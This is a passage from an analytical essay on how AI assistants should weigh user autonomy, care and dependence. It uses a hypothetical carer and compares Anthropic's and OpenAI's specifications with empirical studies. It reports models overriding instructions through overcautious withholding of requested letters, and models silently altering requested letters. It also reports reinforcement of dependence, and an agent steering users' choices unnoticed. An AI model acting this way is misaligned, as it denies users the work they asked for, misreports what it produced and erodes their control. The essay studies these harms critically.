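A caring assistant and a manipulative one may both remember Rosa's troubles, ask after her father and sound pleased to hear from her. Pasandi and Pasandi cite research on the chatbot Replika that found both benefits and harms. In a survey of 1,006 students who used it, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. In a study of 582 forum posts, users showed emotional dependence, and some felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs.

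Edelman and colleagues hope that a clear record of someone's values would let an assistant support those values without encouraging passing impulses. If a user asks for help with healthy living, the assistant might learn that the user cares more about enjoying movement than about test results. But they list telling moral help from subtle manipulation among their open questions. For example, they say that when an AI helps people write down their values, it is hard to tell what people believed from what they merely accepted. Klingefjord's participants also talked to a language model, so the values they named may have come partly from the model. Interviewing the same people again with a differently trained model would be a reasonable check.

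Tang and Green would make it easy for users to leave an AI service, which avoids having to judge the AI's motives. If users can take their data and contacts elsewhere, companies have to compete on the quality of care. This should help with ordinary lock-in, but Replika's users could already cancel, and many stayed because they were attached. For such cases, Pasandi and Pasandi would tell users that the product encourages attachment and require companies to watch for dependence. Another possible test is whether an assistant leaves people more able to manage without it. By that test, an assistant that introduced Rosa to a carers' group would do better than one that became her only confidant, even if she enjoyed the second more.

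### Can anyone measure compliance?

Some norms are harder to check than others. An inspector can see from a log whether an assistant opened a protected file, but whether it respected Rosa's autonomy depends on what it left out, how often it returned to a subject, and how she reacted. Human raters can judge this from a long conversation, but they will disagree, and a developer who averages their scores has recreated the reward function that the norm was supposed to replace.

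Tang proposes measuring how quickly corrective notes appear, how much they reduce polarization, how often an AI's answers cite the rules behind them, and how freely users can switch services. These mostly measure whether institutions work, and an AI could cite the right rule while applying it badly. Civic AI warns that people game any measure that becomes a target, but it also gives each of its six principles one headline public measure. Pasandi and Pasandi acknowledge that Relate has no validated way to assign a product to a tier, and they can't yet draw a sharp line between a useful adaptive tool and an emotional companion.

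Slow public discussion can still govern fast systems. Civic AI proposes that citizens set a system's limits and the conditions for pausing it. The system could act quickly within those limits, and if it crossed one, engineers could roll it back without calling another assembly. This works best for harms that show up immediately. Growing dependence, like the harm in the Replika case, might not cross a limit on any particular day.

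### What goes when the utility function goes?

The proposals depart from the idealized agent to very different degrees:

| Proposal | What happens to the idealized agent |
|---|---|
| Role norms | The assistant need not maximize anyone's utility, though training may still maximize a reward |
| Contractualism under limited resources | It stays, and maximizes expected mutual benefit minus the cost of deciding |
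| Thick models of value | Its preferences gain reasons and structure, but it could still maximize |
| 6-Pack of Care | The framework governs the system from outside and mostly leaves its inner workings alone |
| Relate | The framework judges relationships and companies, whatever the AI maximizes |
| Maternal instincts | It can stay, with a large weight on people's welfare |

Only role norms clearly offer a different account of how an assistant should decide. Without a utility function, researchers lose much of what they can prove about assistants, such as when an AI will defer to a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to formal logics for deriving what a set of norms requires, but researchers still have to combine these with machine learning. Edelman and colleagues list formal guarantees among their open questions. Tang and Green's main safeguard is that people can switch a system off, which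 doesn't work if the system can prevent it.

Losing proofs about Rosa's utility function matters less than it seems, because they protect her only if she has one. Some norms also allow simpler guarantees. An engineer can block an assistant's access to Rosa's private messages and show that the block works. The engineer can't give the same guarantee for an assistant that does whatever maximizes Rosa's utility, because reading the messages might help it do so.

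Norms can conflict, and a list of them may not settle what to do. For example, Rosa's father might ask an AI assistant whether she is moving away. The true answer would frighten him, he would forget it by evening, and Rosa hasn't decided whether to tell him. The assistant should be honest, be kind and respect her confidence. A utility function would combine these norms into one score and produce an answer, good or bad. Without a utility function, the designers have to rank the norms in advance or trust the assistant to weigh them.

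## How would the rules for an assistant differ in practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the AI models Claude and GPT, each had to decide how much to rank in advance and how much to leave to the model. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Both are prose specifications of what the companies want, which isn't always what users get. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

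### What the two companies ask for

OpenAI now groups its guidance for GPT under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that more capable models will meet situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means helping people get better at understanding their situation, making their own choices and acting on them. Care covers paying attention to the situation of anyone the model's work affects, following social and professional norms, and producing dependable work.

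The passage most relevant to Rosa is about reflection, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI thinks a model that only follows instructions literally will fail people where they most need it, but that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. GPT should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can raise these points. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The email seems to be one of them, since most people know they may regret sending an angry email. Rosa's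 case is harder because she might regret either answer to the firm.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, warned the model against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI to optimizing for users' benefit instead of for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms, respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude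 can give it while helping them find other support too. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it more. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Both companies come closest to a procedural account of autonomy, particularly Friedman's, on which a choice is autonomous if it fits what the person cares about on reflection. OpenAI writes of a user's "deeper commitments". It uses reflection to decide when GPT should speak up, and leaves the decision with the user. But Anthropic also uses reflection to distinguish good reliance from bad, which requires Claude to predict what the user would endorse. This can go wrong in a familiar way, because someone who has learned from loneliness to expect nothing better might endorse a bad arrangement on reflection.

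Unlike Oshana, neither company makes autonomy depend on a person's circumstances. Both treat wellbeing separately from autonomy, much as Khader would want, so an assistant can notice that Rosa has too few options without trusting her word less.

They differ more over care. Mowshowitz reads the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as an attempt to describe character and virtue. In October OpenAI dropped the sections "love humanity" and "be curious", and called this retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake, since loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI still asks for the work of care, while Anthropic also wants something like the motive. The two approaches might be impossible to tell apart in a single reply to Rosa, but if the motive matters, it should make a difference in situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

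### One message, four specifications

Take Rosa's request to turn down the job. Suppose the assistant remembers how long she had wanted it and knows that the care home expects to have a place in March. It also knows that her father told her, before his dementia advanced, not to give up her work for him, and that he now becomes frightened whenever she is away overnight.

| What the assistant must do | Its response to Rosa's message | The error it risks |
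|---|---|---|
| Satisfy her stated preference | It sends a polite refusal | One missing fact might have changed her mind |
| Satisfy what she would endorse on reflection | It predicts her considered view, and if it expects regret, asks the firm for more time | It acts on a wrong guess about her |
| Act as a good assistant should | It drafts the refusal, mentions the place in March, and sends the email when she confirms | It does good work within an arrangement that leaves everything to her |
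| Attend to the relations and options around her | It does the same, and offers to look into respite care and to help her ask her brothers for money | It adds to her work, or meddles in a family it knows from one side |

The first specification is the easiest for a developer to check, because the email either went out or it didn't. It also protects Rosa from an assistant that would act on its own views about how daughters should behave. But the assistant would send the refusal even if it had received a message that morning from the care home offering a place.

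The second specification can lead to exactly the same email as the first if the assistant predicts that Rosa would stand by her decision. If it predicts that she wouldn't, a strict reading requires the assistant to act on that forecast, which OpenAI's passage on reflection forbids. Under a milder reading, the assistant tells her what might change her mind, and the second specification is then the same as the third.

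A good assistant's standards limit what it does as well as what it says. A human secretary who discovered the place in March would mention it, but most wouldn't go further and ring the brothers. This restraint is usually a virtue, but professional norms developed for employers who had options. Someone could handle each of Rosa's requests impeccably and still watch her give up her job, then her savings and then her friends.

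Under the fourth specification, the assistant treats Rosa's lack of options as part of the problem it should help with. It also considers her father's wishes, though he can't take part in the conversation. His two messages conflict. One could argue that the earlier one should prevail because he understood more then, or that the later one should because he is frightened now and will be the one alone at night. The assistant can't settle this, but it can remind Rosa of what he once said, if she seems to have forgotten, and help her look for someone he already knows who could stay overnight. A developer would have to state that considering his wishes doesn't give him a veto. Otherwise, an assistant told to attend to relationships could add to the pressure on Rosa to stay.

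OpenAI's definition of care allows some of this, since Rosa's father is among those affected. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, without acting as their representative. Neither company requires its model to look for ways to widen a user's options, and there is a case for leaving that to the user. Rosa might want one email sent and no help with her family, so the fourth specification works best as an offer she can easily decline.

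### An assistant that remembers who she was

The second specification's error already occurs. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether models let what they have learned about a user override a new instruction. In one set of tests, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee called Alex with the model, then asked for a letter that went against the view they had reached. Yang ran this test 45 times with each of six models.

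GPT-5.5 wrote the letter every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro 44 times each, GLM-5 34 times and Kimi K2.6 26 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it only 4 times. It rarely refused outright, but in 38 runs it withheld the letter and asked the user to explain or reconsider. Some caution is defensible because a personnel decision affects other people. But when the same request opened a new conversation, all five models Yang tested this way, including Claude, wrote every letter. The request gave no reason for the user's change of mind, though real users often give one.

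Of the 197 letters the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases. Results were worse in a second scenario, where a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained that email. Of the rest, 45 withheld the email and 36 announced something else, such as a pause.

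Yang then ran an experiment with 360 American adults to test how such behaviour affects people. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter promoting it with help from an AI assistant. They then learned that the main investor was pulling out, chose to withdraw as well, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and randomly assigned them to participants.

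| What the assistant did | Share who sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 61% |
| Questioned or opposed the decision before drafting | 47–60%, depending on the wording |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 12% |

In the last group, 75% sent the suspension letter, and eleven of those 45 people said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. On average, the group rated their assistant as no more inclined to question them or change their minds than people with the obedient assistant rated theirs. The same thing could easily happen to Rosa. She might ask the assistant to write an email turning down the job, but it remembers how much she wanted the job and writes one that thanks the firm and asks for time until April. She sends it because she is tired.

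The 61% is evidence against the natural assumption that a question takes Rosa only the few seconds she needs to answer it, since asking permission reduced sending about as much as open opposition did. It is less clear whether this harmed anyone, partly because the stakes were imaginary. Even among people whose assistant simply obeyed, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so many people's wishes were unsettled, and a pause may have suited some of them.

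In every condition where the assistant raised a question, it did so before supplying a draft. Yang didn't test having the assistant write the refusal Rosa asked for and put one sentence about the March place beside it. Rosa could then send the email without another exchange. I expect this would lose fewer people than a question that delays the draft, but someone should test it.

### Putting dependence into a formula

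A critic might think that an optimizer must overlook this kind of harm. It needn't, because a developer can add dependence to the utility function as a cost. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, score each possible reply like this:

U = autonomy support − dependency risk − 1.25 · coercion risk + 0.35 · supportiveness

The system drafts five replies to a user's message. It writes one of them using a "care signal", which estimates how vulnerable the user is and makes the model's wording less random when that estimate is high. Four small classifiers then estimate the four quantities for each draft, and the system sends the draft with the highest U.

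Manir and Oates built a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic conversations covering six situations, including repeated requests for reassurance, overprotection, and guilt presented as concern. On 200 test conversations, a small language model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.162 on average. The same model trained on preferences derived from U scored 0.342, and the full system scored 0.412. A system that always sent the draft that used the care signal scored −0.150, lower than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

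Most of the full system's gain came from reduced coercion. The coercion score fell from 2.053 to 1.891, which adds about 0.20 to U after weighting, or four-fifths of the improvement. The dependency score fell only from 2.327 to 2.301, which adds 0.026. The test is also partly circular, since the system picks replies using the same classifiers that then grade it. Human judgement would be better evidence, but Manir and Oates had only one person compare 24 pairs of replies. That person preferred the full system's reply 14 times, and random choices would favour it at least that often about 27% of the time. Manir and Oates tested only the fine-tuned baseline on real conversations, and used just ten.

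So the formula shows that a developer can represent dependence, and the experiment says little about whether this one measures it well. The weights raise a further problem, which a toy case makes plain. Suppose Rosa writes late at night that she can't cope. One reply comforts her at length and promises to be there every night. It scores 9 for help and 6 for dependence. Another is nearly as warm, and suggests that she also ring a friend from her carers' group. It scores 7 and 1. If λ is the weight on dependence, the replies are worth

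9 − 6λ and 7 − λ.

The two replies tie at λ = 0.4. At 0.3 the first scores higher, 7.2 to 6.7, and at 0.5 the second scores higher, 6.5 to 6.

Manir and Oates chose their own weights, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3. A company that earns money from frequent visits has a reason to choose a low weight, and a company afraid of lawsuits may choose a weight so high that its assistant answers every confession with a helpline number. Rosa could set the weight herself, which respects her authority, though on her worst nights she might set it to zero. Clinicians or a citizens' assembly could set a default, but any single default will suit some people badly. For a housebound man with nobody to ring, the first reply may be the better one, and a dependence score of 6 might misdescribe what he gets from it.

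### What the evidence on reliance shows

In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI released the largest randomized trial on the emotional side of chatbot use. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the randomization can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

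The best evidence from real conversations is an analysis of 1.5 million exchanges with Claude that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published in early 2026. They used automated classifiers to find exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, so the results measure potential harm rather than actual harm. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand exchanges, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have up to ten thousand severe cases. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which is a problem for any developer who trains on user approval.

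A trial of experts found much stronger deference. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. On each of several judgement calls, a coin toss decided, without the specialists' knowledge, which of two defensible options the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. The option the agent favoured for the final recommendation had a smaller and uncertain effect on what they recommended, of about 17 percentage points.

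More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so the agent led no one into error. The result still matters for Rosa, because checking whether she endorses a choice on reflection can't detect an influence that has already supplied her reasons. If the same assistant advises a million carers, its slight preference for one answer could also decide many close calls in the same direction.

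None of these studies shows why people turn to a chatbot. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which people valued chatbots for being always available, not judging them, and sparing their friends the burden. A carer awake at three in the morning has good reason to want all of that. People who post on Reddit about chatbots aren't typical users, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't show how common the benefits or the dependence are.

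### Needing help and lacking power over it

Counting hours of use or requests for reassurance treats all reliance as the same. Research on technology for disabled people offers a better way to distinguish kinds of reliance. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, reviewed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 and found that researchers often equated autonomy with doing things alone, but disabled people often wanted something else. A wheelchair user may prefer to have a carer do a task because doing it alone takes more effort than it is worth. Someone who gets about alone still relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs.

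Jang and colleagues distinguish whether a person acts alone or with others from whether that person chooses the arrangement and its terms. They use "dependence" only for terms that someone else imposes. On this view, a person can be dependent while alone, for instance if a council replaces a social worker with an app and offers no alternative.

Suppose Rosa uses her assistant every evening to fill in benefit forms. She relies on it heavily, but she could change how it helps, take her records elsewhere or ask her brother to do the forms. This is no worse than relying on an accountant. Now suppose the assistant is the only one she confides in, and its maker can change its personality or raise the price overnight. She may spend less time each day confiding in it than she did on the forms, but she is much more vulnerable. A dependence score based on the number of messages would wrongly rate her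 reliance on it for forms as the more serious of the two.

The distinction misses some cases. A compulsive user may be formally free to leave but unable to. The specialists in the deference trial could have overruled their agent at any point, but they usually followed it, and few mentioned it afterwards. So harmful reliance includes at least two more cases, when people want to stop but can't and when they can't see how the system is steering them. A developer can look for the first by asking users whether they have tried to cut down. Detecting the second requires experiments like the one with the coin toss, because users can't report what they haven't noticed.

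### Overruling Rosa or obeying her

How far an assistant should defer depends partly on what someone has asked it to do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers, tailored to each person's values, on eight everyday dilemmas. When choosing whom to ask, people most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, 8 to 10 percentage points more than either rival. That preference weakened in new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people welcome a challenge when they want advice and are warier of handing over control.

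The assistant therefore has considerable freedom to disagree with Rosa if she asks what she should do about the job, but far less if she tells it to send a refusal. In that case, one mention of the March place is enough, and the email should say what she asked for.

Refusing a request because it could harm someone else isn't paternalistic, since it doesn't override the user's judgement about their own life. Suppose Rosa asks for help locking her father in the house overnight while she travels to an interview. An assistant that only satisfied her stated preference would help her choose the lock. The assistant should instead refuse, explain that her father could be trapped in a fire, and help her find someone to stay with him.

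Reliance that builds up slowly is the hardest case, because no single request does any harm. If Rosa has asked for reassurance sixty nights in a row, refusing her on the sixty-first would be cruel and arbitrary. A report in Yang's collection suggests a better approach. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Rosa's assistant could tell her what it has noticed and ask whether she would like it to do anything differently, such as reminding her of her carers' group when she writes late at night. Rosa would then be setting the rule herself, but she must also be able to cancel it on a bad night. Otherwise, her earlier decision would override what she wants when she needs comfort.
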